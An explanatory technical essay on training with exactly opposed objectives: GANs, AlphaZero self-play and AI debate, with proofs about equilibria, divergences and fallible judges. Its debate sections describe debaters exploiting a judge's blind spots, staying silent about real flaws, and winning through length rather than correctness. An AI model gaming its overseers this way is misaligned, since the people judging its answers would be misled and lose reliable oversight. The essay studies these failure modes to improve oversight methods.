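# Training with exactly opposed objectives: GANs, self-play and AI debate

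## What it means for one objective to be the negation of another

Several methods for training machine-learning systems set two players against each other. One player's reward is exactly the negative of the other's, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game, and their theory of it goes back to a theorem John von Neumann proved in 1928.

Researchers have applied the idea in three main settings. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one neural network (the generator) makes samples such as pictures and a second (the discriminator) learns to tell them from real data. In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against itself or its earlier versions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*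 (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train AlphaZero. Starting from random moves and the rules, AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed AI debate, which would train two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. The hope was that a person who could not answer a hard question alone could still tell which side had the better argument.

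The minus sign determines how the two objectives relate, but not what either one rewards. Something else in the setup has to determine that, and many of the possible failures arise in that part.

### Payoffs, best responses and the value of a game

Two players, A and B, each pick a strategy, *a* and *b*, and a payoff function *u* assigns the pair a number, *u(a, b)*. A's reward is *u(a, b)* and B's is −*u(a, b)*, so A tries to maximize the number and B tries to minimize it. A strategy can be a single move, a complete plan for playing chess, or all the weights of a neural network. It can also involve chance, in which case *u* is the average payoff.

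The standard example is Matching Pennies, which *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) uses to introduce zero-sum games. Each player shows heads or tails. If the coins match, A gets 1 and B gets −1; if they differ, A gets −1 and B gets 1. A best response is a strategy that does best against a fixed opponent, so if B always shows heads, A's best response is to show heads too. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, when each is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing alone. No pair of fixed choices in Matching Pennies is an equilibrium, because one player would always gain by switching. In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal odds, and the average payoff is 0.

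Suppose A commits to a strategy first, and B replies with whatever hurts A most. The highest payoff A can guarantee is the maximum over *a* of the minimum over *b* of *u(a, b)*. If B commits first instead, the lowest payoff B can hold A to is the minimum over *b* of the maximum over *a*. These two numbers can be far apart if the players can't randomise (in Matching Pennies they are −1 and 1). Von Neumann proved that they are equal in any finite two-player zero-sum game if the players can randomise. This shared number is called the value of the game, and it is A's expected payoff at every equilibrium.

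The proof in Shoham and Leyton-Brown's textbook shows where the minus sign matters. Let *v* be A's payoff at some equilibrium. B is playing a best response there, so B is maximising −*u*, which is the same as minimising *u*. So *v* is the lowest payoff A's strategy can get, and A can guarantee at least *v* by playing it. A can't guarantee more than *v*, because A would then gain by switching to the strategy with the better guarantee, and the pair would not be an equilibrium. If B had an unrelated reward, B's best response might not minimise *u*, and the argument that A can guarantee *v* would fail.

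The main benefit of exact opposition is that a player that has learned its equilibrium strategy gets at least *v* whatever its opponent does. But this guarantee applies only to the payoff as measured by *u*.

Many training set-ups give the players *r* and 1 − *r* rather than *u* and −*u*. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, sampled an AI judge's vote eight times per debate; if six votes went to the first debater, that debater received 0.75 and its critic 0.25. A game like this, in which the rewards always add up to the same number, is called constant-sum. It is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game, because adding a constant to a player's reward raises every option by the same amount and so doesn't change the ranking of the options, the best responses or the equilibria. Subtracting ½ from each player's reward turns *r* and 1 −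 *r* into *r* − ½ and ½ − *r*, which sum to zero.

Multiplying one player's rewards by a positive number also leaves best responses unchanged. The online essay *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* gives a version of Matching Pennies in which one player stands to win 100 and the other 1. The rewards no longer have a constant sum, but the best responses are the same as in the ordinary game. In *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets*, Tewolde and Conitzer (2024) proved that, among transformations that act player by player and strategy by strategy, only multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant preserves best responses in general.

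If the players may randomise, every game of pure conflict can be turned into a zero-sum game by rescaling the payoffs. Pure conflict here means that any change of strategies either leaves both expected payoffs unchanged or raises one and lowers the other. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved this result in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, after textbooks had long stated it without proof.

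Equivalent objectives here have the same equilibria, but they can still train differently. Under plain gradient training, multiplying one network's reward by 100 makes its weights move 100 times as far at each step. The objectives in real systems are also not always exactly opposed. Kenton and colleagues subtracted a penalty from a critic's reward when it ran over its word limit but did not add that amount to the other debater's reward, so the rewards did not always sum to 1. The GAN variant that works better in practice is not zero-sum either, as Goodfellow (2016) explained in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*.

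In a zero-sum game, no outcome is better for both players than another, so they have no reason to collude. Small, well-meant changes to the rewards can undo this. Suppose a debater, B, has a 48% chance of winning and notices a flaw in A's case that is hard to explain. If B raises it, B wins 45% of the time, A wins 43%, and the judge is too confused to decide in the other 12%. If the players split the reward for an undecided debate, B's expected reward for raising the flaw is 0.51, compared with 0.48 for staying silent, so B raises it. But if the designers try to encourage clear debates by giving both sides nothing when the judge can't decide, B's expected reward for raising the flaw falls to 0.45. B then does better by keeping quiet about a real flaw, which also benefits A.

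### The opponent, the judge and the standard

The opponent, the judge and the standard are easy to confuse in discussions of these methods. The opponent is the other player, whose reward is negated. The judge is whatever computes *u*, and the standard is what the designers want *u* to measure.

| Setting | Players | Judge | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | Generator and discriminator | Labels that record which samples are real | Resemblance to real data |
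| Board game | The two sides, often copies of one program | The rules of the game | Winning under those rules |
| Debate | Two debaters | A person or model that gives a verdict | The truth or correctness of the answer |

The confusion is most likely with GANs, because the discriminator's job sounds like a judge's. It looks at a sample and estimates the probability that it is real. But the discriminator can be wrong, and training penalizes it for errors, so its estimates have to be compared with labels that come from somewhere else. In Goodfellow's tutorial, the discriminator trains on one batch from the dataset, where every label is 1, and one batch from the generator, where every label is 0. The training program can assign these labels automatically because it knows where each batch came from. Goodfellow compares the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police. The labels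 would then correspond to the mint's records of which notes it printed.

Goodfellow also points out that one could call the arrangement cooperative. The discriminator in effect estimates how much more common a sample is in the data than in the generator's output, and the generator learns from that estimate, as a pupil learns from a teacher. "Opposed" describes the players' rewards, so a player with the opposite reward can still be the best available source of information.

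In a board game, the rules serve as the judge. Silver and colleagues used them to score the final position of each AlphaZero game as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win. AlphaZero also contains a network that estimates the likely result from mid-game positions, but training corrects those estimates against the final score, so they are part of the player rather than the judge. Here the judge and the standard are the same, at least for designers who want only wins. Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero as a debate in which the rules of Go have replaced the human judge. A novice who cannot tell whether one of AlphaZero's moves is good can still watch the countermoves to the end of the game and count the score.

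Debate proper has no such rulebook. In Irving and colleagues' version, two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. The judge then picks a winner, following an instruction in ordinary language, such as to choose the agent "who said the most useful true thing". Each agent maximises its probability of winning, so its reward depends on the truth only through the judge's decision. *u* tracks truth if the judge follows the instruction well, but if the judge prefers confident speakers, *u* tracks confidence and both debaters are still trained on it.

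Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, define winning a debate separately from being right. The second debater's utility is minus the first's, and the judge is a parameter of those utilities, not a third player. A separate function measures how far the winning answer is from the truth. Their examples show that the gap between the convincing answer and the right one varies with the question. For a system of algebraic equations or a game of Go, it is easy to establish who won, so the two answers are the same. When the question is which restaurant to visit or which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial, a compelling lie may win.

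Kenton and colleagues kept the judge separate from the standard of correctness in a training run. Their debates were about mathematics problems with known answers, so a program could check each final answer against the reference. They used that check only to measure how training was going. The debaters' rewards came from the AI judge's votes, together with the penalties for length and format. This let the researchers see when reward and correctness diverged, which designers cannot do on the questions for which they would want debate.

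### Plain and showy arguments

In an invented example, two debaters, A and B, argue before a judge about a question with two possible answers. A defends the true answer and B defends the false one. Each can argue either plainly or in a showy style that is confident, long and ornate. A's reward is the probability that the judge rules for A, and B's reward is 1 minus that probability.

If a careful judge rules for A with probability 0.8 however the two debaters argue, style makes no difference to either of them. Every pair of strategies is therefore an equilibrium, and the value of the game is 0.8.

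A swayable judge responds to style. The entries below are the probabilities that this judge rules for A.

| | B plain | B showy |
|---|---|---|
| **A plain** | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **A showy** | 0.9 | 0.6 |

A does better by being showy whatever B does, getting 0.9 rather than 0.8 if B is plain and 0.6 rather than 0.4 if B is showy. B's reward is 1 minus A's, so B also does better by being showy, getting 0.6 rather than 0.2 if A is plain and 0.4 rather than 0.1 if A is showy. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to be showy, and the true answer then wins with probability 0.6.

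The two players' rewards add up to 1 in every cell, whether the judge is careful or swayable, so their objectives are exactly opposed in both games. The same would be true if the judge tossed a coin, since each side's expected reward would be ½ in every cell. Exact opposition depends on how the designers divide the payoff between the players, not on how good the judge is.

Training the players makes the verdicts less accurate here. Two untrained debaters who happened to argue plainly would lead the judge to the right verdict 80% of the time. Training moves them towards the equilibrium, where the rate is 60%. A and the designers would prefer that both players argue plainly, but B would refuse, because its chance of winning would drop from 0.4 to 0.2. Any restraint therefore has to come from whoever sets the rules. Kenton and colleagues met this problem in practice. In early trials without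 a word limit, the critic's output grew long, the judge favoured length, and the critic won on almost all problems. Capping the critic's words restored the balance, but it also excluded some detailed criticism that might have helped the judge.

The result in this example depends on the numbers chosen. Irving and colleagues rest their hopes for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. In the example, it would be a claim about the entries in the table. With 0.6 in the bottom right corner, truth still wins more often than not. With 0.45 there, both players would have the same reasons to be showy, but the false answer would usually win. Theorems about zero-sum games can't establish which table is accurate. In OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter public statement of the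 proposal, Amodei and Irving conceded that people might turn out to be poor judges, either because they can't judge even the simplest disputed facts or because they believe what they want to believe.

The table also has no entry for truth. We describe A as defending the true answer only for the reader's benefit. If we swapped "true" and "false" in the description but kept the four probabilities the same, both players should argue exactly as before.

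Without a judge, the only condition on the rewards is that A's is minus B's. Adding that B's is minus A's only restates the same equation. Any function *u* can be A's reward if B's is −*u*, including one that rewards A for lying or one that rewards A for using the letter *e*. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), a theoretical paper, reflects this dependence on the judge in its notation. It writes the debate game as *G(V, x)*, where *x* is the input and *V* is the verifier that acts as judge. The first player's expected payoff is the probability that *V* accepts, and the second player's is 1 minus that. Changing *V* changes the game, and without a *V* neither player has anything to maximise.

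## Proofs about GANs: how real data fix both objectives

The judge in a GAN is a record of which samples are real, so we can prove what two ideal players would do. When Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs, they proved that with unlimited data and networks of unlimited capacity, the generator's best strategy is to reproduce the data distribution exactly. Real datasets and networks are limited, and later proofs show what can go wrong as a result.

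### The payoff and the best discriminator

The generator *G* turns random noise *z* into a sample *G(z)*, and *D(x)* is the probability that the discriminator *D* gives to a sample *x* being real. The payoff is

V(D, G) = average of log D(x) over real samples + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated samples.

The discriminator maximises V and the generator minimises it. The first term rewards the discriminator for giving real samples high probabilities, and the second rewards it for giving generated samples low ones. With natural logarithms, a real sample that gets 0.9 contributes −0.11 and one that gets 0.1 contributes −2.30. Confident mistakes lower V sharply, so the discriminator does best by outputting accurate probabilities rather than extreme ones.

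The generator can change only the second term, which doesn't include the real data. As Goodfellow points out, the generator therefore learns about the data only through the discriminator.

To find the best discriminator against a fixed generator, let p_data(x) be the probability of *x* in the real data and p_g(x) its probability in the generator's output. The sample *x* then contributes

p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))

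to the payoff. A discriminator of unlimited capacity can choose *D(x)* separately for every *x*, so it can maximise each contribution on its own. The derivative is zero where p_data(x)/D(x) = p_g(x)/(1 − D(x)), which gives

D∗(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)).

If a certain picture is three times as common in the data as in the generator's output, D∗ gives it ¾.

The next step is to put D∗ back into the payoff. Let *m* be the average of the two distributions, (p_data + p_g)/2. Then D∗ is ½ · p_data/m, and 1 − D∗ is ½ · p_g/m. The two factors of ½ contribute −log 2 each, or −log 4 together. What remains is the average of log(p_data/m) over the real data plus the average of log(p_g/m) over the generated samples. Each of these is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero only if they are identical. Half their sum is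 the Jensen-Shannon divergence, or JSD, so

V(D∗, G) = 2 · JSD(p_data, p_g) − log 4.

The JSD ranges from 0 for identical distributions to log 2, about 0.69, for distributions that don't overlap. The payoff against the best discriminator therefore lies between −1.39 and 0, and the generator reaches the minimum only by matching the data distribution.

The value of the game is also −log 4. A generator that matches the data holds the discriminator to −log 4 or less, because log D + log(1 − D) is highest at D = ½. A discriminator that always answers ½ gets exactly −log 4 against any generator. Neither player can improve on its guarantee, so the two strategies form an equilibrium, where the discriminator can do no better than chance at telling real data from generated data.

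At equilibrium, the discriminator always outputs ½, so every generator does equally well against it, including one that outputs noise. The generator stays at the data distribution because the discriminator would adjust if the generator moved away.

### A case with two outcomes

Suppose the dataset contains equal numbers of cats and dogs, and the generator makes cats 90% of the time.

| | Cat | Dog |
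|---|---|---|
| **p_data** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **p_g** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **D∗** | 0.5/1.4 ≈ 0.36 | 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 |

The best discriminator rates a cat as probably generated and a dog as probably real. It can't be certain about any single picture, since both kinds come from both sources. Its payoff is

0.5 log 0.36 + 0.5 log 0.83 + 0.9 log 0.64 + 0.1 log 0.17 ≈ −1.18.

That is about 0.20 above −log 4, and the divergence is half of this difference, about 0.10 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). The generator can lower the payoff by making more dogs, because D∗ rates dogs as more likely to be real. If the generator makes equal numbers and the discriminator adjusts, both entries for D∗ become 0.5 and the payoff falls to −1.39.

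If the dataset were 90% cats instead, this generator would already be at the equilibrium, and one that made equal numbers of each would have to change, even though the networks and the minus sign would be the same. The formula for D∗ contains p_data, which neither player can alter, so a new dataset changes what both of them should do.

The proof holds whether or not the dataset is a good one. If cats and dogs are equally common in the world but the person who collected the pictures mostly photographed cats, the generator's best strategy is to reproduce that imbalance. The payoff then accurately measures resemblance to the dataset, but not how well the generator meets the standard the designers intended.

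The labels matter in the same way. Goodfellow gives the best discriminator for the case where the training targets are 1 − α for real samples and β for generated ones, instead of 1 and 0:

D∗(x) = ((1 − α) p_data(x) + β p_g(x)) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)).

When α and β are both ½, the labels carry no information, and the formula gives ½ for every sample whatever the generator does. The two objectives are still exact negatives of each other, but training no longer pushes the generator's output to resemble the data.

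### A discriminator of limited capacity

Real discriminators have a fixed number of weights, so they can't choose *D(x)* separately for every possible picture. For example, suppose the data contain black cats, white cats, black dogs and white dogs in equal numbers, and the discriminator can tell cats from dogs but not black from white. If the generator makes only black animals, half cats and half dogs, this discriminator's best output is ½ for every picture. The payoff is −1.39, just as if the generator had matched the data. An unlimited discriminator would raise the payoff to −0.95, because the actual divergence is about 0.22, twice as large as in the example with too many cats.

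All the labels in this case are correct. The generator misses half the data, but the pair is still an equilibrium because the discriminator is too weak to detect the omission. A discriminator output of ½ everywhere can mean either that the generator has matched the data or that this discriminator can't distinguish generated data from real data.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that every discriminator of limited size has this kind of blind spot. Take a discriminator with *p* weights and a small tolerance ε. Draw about p/ε² samples from the real distribution, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and let the generator output only those samples, over and over. With high probability, no setting of the discriminator's weights earns more than ε above what it would get by always answering ½. (The proof replaces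 the logarithm with a bounded function, because log D goes to minus infinity as D approaches 0.)

For one fixed discriminator, the average output on *n* random samples is within ε of its average over the whole distribution, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in nε². The weights have infinitely many possible settings, but nearly equal settings give nearly equal outputs, so it is enough to check a finite grid of them. The size of that grid grows roughly exponentially in the number of weights, *p*. Once nε² is somewhat larger than *p*, it is almost certain that every discriminator on the grid will have an average output on the same *n* samples that is within ε of its average over the real distribution.

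For a million weights and a tolerance of 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million pictures. That is a long list, but Arora and colleagues note that the number of distinct peaks in a realistic distribution may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, and a picture has thousands of dimensions. More training data wouldn't help the discriminator, because its number of weights limits it. The theorem shows that the payoff allows such a generator, not that training will produce one.

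Removing the limit on the discriminator would create a different problem. Because real datasets are finite, an unlimited discriminator could memorise the training pictures and reject everything else. Arora and colleagues show that a finite sample from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution has the maximum possible JSD, log 2, from the distribution it came from, however many points it contains. A generator that had learned the true distribution perfectly would then get the worst possible score, and one that copied the training set would get the best. A limited discriminator avoids this because, given enough samples, its measurement on the training set is close to the one it would make on the full distribution. However, it measures a weaker kind of resemblance.

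### When the game has no equilibrium

The ideal proof also assumes that some setting of the generator matches the data. When none does, an equilibrium may not exist. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) proved this for a very simple GAN in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*. The data follow a Gaussian distribution centred at zero with a standard deviation above 1. The generator multiplies Gaussian noise by a matrix and adds a shift, and a cap on the matrix keeps the standard deviation of the output at 1 or below in every direction. Designers often put similar caps on real generators to make training more stable.

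In one dimension, suppose the data have standard deviation 2 and the generator's output is centred at zero with standard deviation 1. The data are more spread out, so a point far from the centre is more likely to be real. D∗ is 0.33 at zero and 0.94 at a distance of 3. Against this discriminator, the generator lowers its loss by shifting all its output to one side. After the discriminator adjusts, the generator can lower its loss by shifting again. The proof shows that this happens at every setting the cap allows. Once the discriminator is at its best response, the generator's loss is strictly concave in the shift, meaning that its graph curves downwards everywhere, so no shift minimises it.

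The problem arises because the generator must pick one shift. If it could choose the shift at random for each sample, from a Gaussian with variance 3, its output would have variance 1 + 3 = 4 and match the data exactly. Randomising would therefore restore the equilibrium with D = ½, just as it gives Matching Pennies an equilibrium.

Arora and colleagues had proved a general result of this kind. If each generator can come close to producing any single point, a mixture of roughly p/ε² generators and a discriminator that always answers ½ form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than about ε by changing. One larger network, with about p² weights, can replace the mixture. But each generator in the mixture may produce little more than a single picture, so the mixture can be the same long list of samples that a limited discriminator fails to detect. The theorem guarantees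 that an approximate equilibrium exists, but not that the generated samples resemble the data in any stronger sense than fooling such a discriminator.

A GAN can have an equilibrium even when its generator can't match the data. Farnia and Ozdaglar found that the Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability, has one when the data are narrower than anything the generator can make.

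They also tested whether trained GANs end up at an equilibrium. They trained three standard designs on two image datasets, handwritten digits and celebrity faces, for 200,000 generator steps each. They then froze the discriminator and trained only the generator for up to 10,000 more steps. At an equilibrium, this could not have lowered the generator's loss. In all six cases the loss fell quickly while the images got much worse. The trained discriminator was useful for training the generator only while it was also being updated, because the generator could exploit a frozen one.

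Farnia and Ozdaglar proposed a weaker notion, the proximal equilibrium, which lets the discriminator adjust to a change in the generator before that change is scored. The score uses the best discriminator near the current one, with a penalty for moving far. They proved that the best generator in a Wasserstein GAN always has an equilibrium of this kind. When they repeated the test with the new objective, picture quality mostly did not decline.

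Even where an ordinary equilibrium exists, training may not find it. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator converges to the data distribution if the discriminator reaches its best response at every step and the generator adjusts its probabilities directly, in small enough steps. In practice, training adjusts a network's weights instead, which loses the convexity the proof relies on. The deep learning theory book *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates the problem with a game in which one player picks *x* to minimise the product *xy* and the other picks *y* to maximise it. The equilibrium is at (0, 0). If both players take gradient steps of size η at the same time, *x* becomes x − ηy and *y* becomes y + ηx. The squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + η² with each step, so the players circle the equilibrium and slowly drift away from it. For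 GANs built from neural networks, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that alternating gradient steps can produce cycles or stop at points that are not guaranteed to be equilibria.

### The non-saturating loss

In the game described so far, the generator minimises the average of log(1 − D(G(z))), the part of the discriminator's payoff that the generator can influence. This works poorly early in training, when the samples are bad and the discriminator confidently rejects them.

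A discriminator computes a raw score *s* and converts it to a probability d = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that the picture is real. The slope of log(1 − d) with respect to *s* is −d. If the discriminator gives a generated picture a probability of 0.001, the slope has size 0.001, and the generator learns almost nothing. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the generator should maximise log d instead of minimising log(1 − d). The slope of log d is 1 − d, which is 0.999 for the same picture, so the signal is about a thousand times stronger. With this non-saturating loss, the generator minimises the average of −log D(G(z)).

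The non-saturating loss is not the negation of the discriminator's loss. On a generated sample, the discriminator's loss is −log(1 − d) and the generator's is −log d. Their sum is 1.39 when d is 0.5 and 2.41 when d is 0.1, so the game is neither zero-sum nor constant-sum. Raising d on any single sample still lowers the generator's loss and raises the discriminator's, but by different amounts, and this can change which generator scores better over a whole batch. Suppose one generator makes samples that all get 0.5, and another makes half that get 0.9 and half that get 0.1. The second gets a higher average reward than the first under the exact negation (1.20 against 0.69) but a lower one under the non-saturating loss (−1.20 against −0.69). Because the ranking reverses, no rescaling of the rewards could turn one game into the other.

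Most GANs use this non-saturating version. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (Fedus, Rosca and colleagues, 2017) traced it to the code for the original GAN paper, where even the published experiments used the non-saturating loss. The 2017 paper also disputes that GAN training has to reduce a divergence at every step. *UCD* (2025), which presents a method for improving GAN discriminators, still trains its generators with the non-saturating loss. Wasserstein GANs, by contrast, keep the two losses exactly opposed.

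Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the change leaves the fixed point of training where it was. This is true if the generator can match the data. When it does, D is ½ everywhere, so no small change to a sample alters its score, and the slope of either loss is zero. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues, 2020) showed that it is not true in general. Against the best discriminator, the exact negation leads the generator to minimise the JSD, while the non-saturating loss leads it to minimise the KL divergence from *m*, the average of the two distributions, to the data. Both divergences are zero when the generator matches the data, but when it can't, they can favour different generators.

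Suppose the dataset is 49% cats, 49% dogs and 2% blurred pictures, and the generator has only two settings. The first makes only cats. The second makes 25% cats, 25% dogs and 50% blurred pictures.

| | Only cats | Half blurred |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact negation (JSD)** | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| **Non-saturating (KL from *m* to data)** | 0.14 | 0.46 |

Lower numbers are better for the generator. The exact negation is lower for the generator that covers both animals, despite its blurred pictures. The non-saturating loss is lower for the generator that makes only cats, because it penalises samples that are rare in the data much more heavily than it penalises missing a common kind.

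Shannon and colleagues confirmed the difference by using data with two overlapping bell curves to train a generator that could produce only one. The two losses led to different curves, each close to the one that minimises that loss's divergence. The researchers suggest that this preference helps explain why GANs tend to make sharp pictures with little variety. Goodfellow had doubted that the choice of divergence was the cause, because GANs trained to minimise other divergences also left out whole kinds of picture.

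## Proofs about debate when the judge can err

GAN training uses a reliable record of which samples are real, but a debate judge has to decide from what the debaters say. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that debate can settle extremely hard questions if the judge makes no mistakes on much easier ones. Later papers consider judges who hear only part of the evidence or make mistakes that the debaters can predict.

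### The PSPACE result

Complexity theorists sort problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. NP contains the questions for which an algorithm can check a "yes" in polynomial time given the right evidence, such as a completed sudoku. PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An algorithm can reuse memory, so PSPACE includes computations with exponentially many steps, such as working out perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

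The judge in the theorem is a polynomial-time algorithm *H* that outputs yes or no. Without help, *H* can answer only questions in P. If a debater, Alice, supplies evidence *x*, *H* can handle NP, because the answer is yes whenever some *x* makes *H(q, x)* equal 1 for the question *q*. If a second debater, Bob, can reply with *y*, Alice wins only if

there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H(q, x, y)* = 1.

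Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate can settle every question in PSPACE. This follows because a textbook theorem lets us write any PSPACE question as an alternating formula of this kind, and the formula is true exactly when Alice has a winning strategy.

The proof assumes that the judge, *H*, evaluates the finished debate correctly. For each problem, some *H* does this, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular person or model will. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect trainable systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The result also covers only which answer wins, so a debater with the correct answer could still have other aims.

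Their example is counting the primes below a very large number, but the method can be shown with a small one. The six primes below 16 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many lie in 0–7 and how many in 8–15, and her two numbers must add up to seven, so at least one is false. If she says four and three, Bob points to the upper half, which contains only two. Alice splits that half, Bob again points to a part with a false count, and after four splits in total they reach a single number, such as 15, that Alice has called prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. For the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, the debate would need 100 splits, while testing every number would take about 10³⁰ checks.

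Now suppose the judge is right about every number except 15, which it labels prime. Alice can win by claiming there are seven primes and telling the truth about everything except 15. If Bob challenges any other part of her count, he is challenging a true claim, and if he leads the debate to 15, the judge sides with Alice. If she gives the correct total of six, Bob can lead the debate to 15 and win. Optimal debate therefore produces the answer seven, which this judge would also get by testing all 16 numbers. One error among 16 numbers is enough to make the verdict wrong every time, and so is one error among the roughly 10³⁰ numbers below 2¹⁰⁰.

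Irving has since described debate in similar terms, as a fast way to evaluate a computation too large to run in full. If people's answers are systematically biased, the full computation may be unsafe, and in that case a debate that reproduces it faithfully will be unsafe too.

Few real debates end in a question as clear as whether 15 is prime. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much an experiment bears on whether an AI system is scheming. Experts may disagree about that even when they consider it separately from the larger question. Breaking a question down still helps if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole, but it is unclear whether they do in alignment research.

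### When the judge hears too little

A judge can also reach the wrong verdict without getting any single fact wrong. In Kovařík and Carey's debate game, the two debaters know the state of the world, but the judge doesn't. The debaters choose their answers at the same time and then take turns arguing. The judge can run one experiment to check a fact, and then the debaters receive rewards *u₁* and *u₂* = −*u₁*. The answer of the debater with the higher reward becomes the outcome. Replacing the judge can change the rewards, which arguments are allowed and when the debate stops, but not the facts.

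In the model, a debate is truth-promoting in a given world if every outcome that can occur at any equilibrium is correct. If every such outcome is within some distance of the truth, the debate is truth-promoting to within that distance. A debate therefore doesn't qualify merely because honest play is one of several equilibria.

Kovařík and Carey then study a simple version called feature debate. The world is a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and each argument reveals the value of one feature. The debaters don't lie about features, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. After a fixed number of arguments, the judge forms a belief *b* about the right answer, and the first debater's reward is

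*u₁* = |*b* − *a₂*| − |*b* − *a₁*|,

where *a₁* and *a₂* are the two answers. Each debater wants the judge's belief to end up close to its own answer and far from the opponent's.

If the answers differ, the debater with the higher answer tries to raise *b* and the other tries to lower it. Suppose both argue optimally. Let *L* be the final belief if the debater with the higher answer speaks first, and *U* the final belief if that debater speaks second. The last speaker can respond to everything said before, so *L* is never above *U*. Kovařík and Carey proved that, if a coin toss decides who speaks first, the optimal answers are exactly those between *L* and *U*. An answer outside this range loses on average to one inside it. The debate is therefore truth-promoting to within the distance between the truth and the end of the range farther from it.

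Suppose the true answer is 1 if three particular features are all 1, and 0 otherwise. The judge correctly regards each feature as a fair coin toss, so its initial belief is 0.125. All three features are in fact 1, and each debater gets one argument. Alice, who wants to raise the belief, reveals that one of the three is 1, which raises it to 0.25. Bob, who wants to lower it, reveals an irrelevant feature, because revealing another of the three would raise it to 0.5. The result is the same if Bob goes first, so *L* and *U* are both 0.25, and 0.25 is the only optimal answer for either debater. The truth is 1, so the error is 0.75. If Alice gave the true answer and Bob said 0.25, her reward would be −0.75 and his would be 0.75.

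| Arguments per debater | Final belief and best answer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

With three arguments, Alice can reveal everything relevant without Bob's help. More generally, a debate in this model is truth-promoting if the answer depends on no more features than each debater has arguments. With one argument too few, the judge's error can be almost 1. This would happen if the judge thought a feature was very unlikely to be 1, instead of equally likely to be 0 or 1, because its belief would then stay near 0 until Alice revealed the last feature.

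The worst case here is also uncommon. Seven times in eight, at least one of the three features is 0, and Bob settles the question correctly by revealing it. The average error with one argument each is only about 0.09, but this low figure depends on the judge's expectations being right. If each feature were 1 in 95% of cases and the judge still thought 0 and 1 were equally likely, the average error would be about 0.64. Kovařík and Carey warn that failures they found in worst-case worlds could become normal with a biased judge.

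The judge in this model also ignores that debaters choose their evidence. Bob would have revealed a 0 if there had been one, so his stalling suggests that all three features are 1. A judge who reasoned this way could reach the right answer after one argument from each side, if Bob knew the features and argued well. The error of 0.75 therefore comes partly from the short debate and partly from the judge's rule for interpreting it.

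On other questions, the last speaker has too much influence. Suppose the answer is 1 if an odd number of features are 1, and the judge expects nearly all of them to be 0. Each newly revealed 1 then flips the judge's confident belief about the answer, so whoever speaks last can win. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for this by reversing the order of the debaters. If that changes their rewards a lot, *L* and *U* are far apart and at least one optimal answer must be badly wrong. A small change doesn't rule out a badly wrong answer, since the order has no effect in the three-feature example.

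Debate does better when each argument is independent evidence, as in a list of pros and cons. Suppose Alice has two facts that multiply the odds in her favour by 4 and by 2, while each of Bob's two facts multiplies the odds in his favour by 3. Starting from even odds, a judge who hears only each debater's strongest fact reaches odds of 4 to 3 for Alice, or 57%. All four facts would give 8 to 9, or 47%. The short debate favours the wrong side, but the judge is off by only 10 percentage points, because the error depends on the difference between the evidence that each side left out. Both debaters also do best to present their strongest evidence first, so the judge can sometimes stop early, once the remaining arguments are too weak to change the result.

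### Allowing for errors in unknown places

More arguments don't help if the judge misreads them in a predictable way. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched an analysis in which debaters exploit such errors by steering towards the judge's blind spots. The judge who mistook 15 for a prime had such a blind spot. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), also from the institute, lists systematic human error among the open problems for a safety argument that relies on debate.

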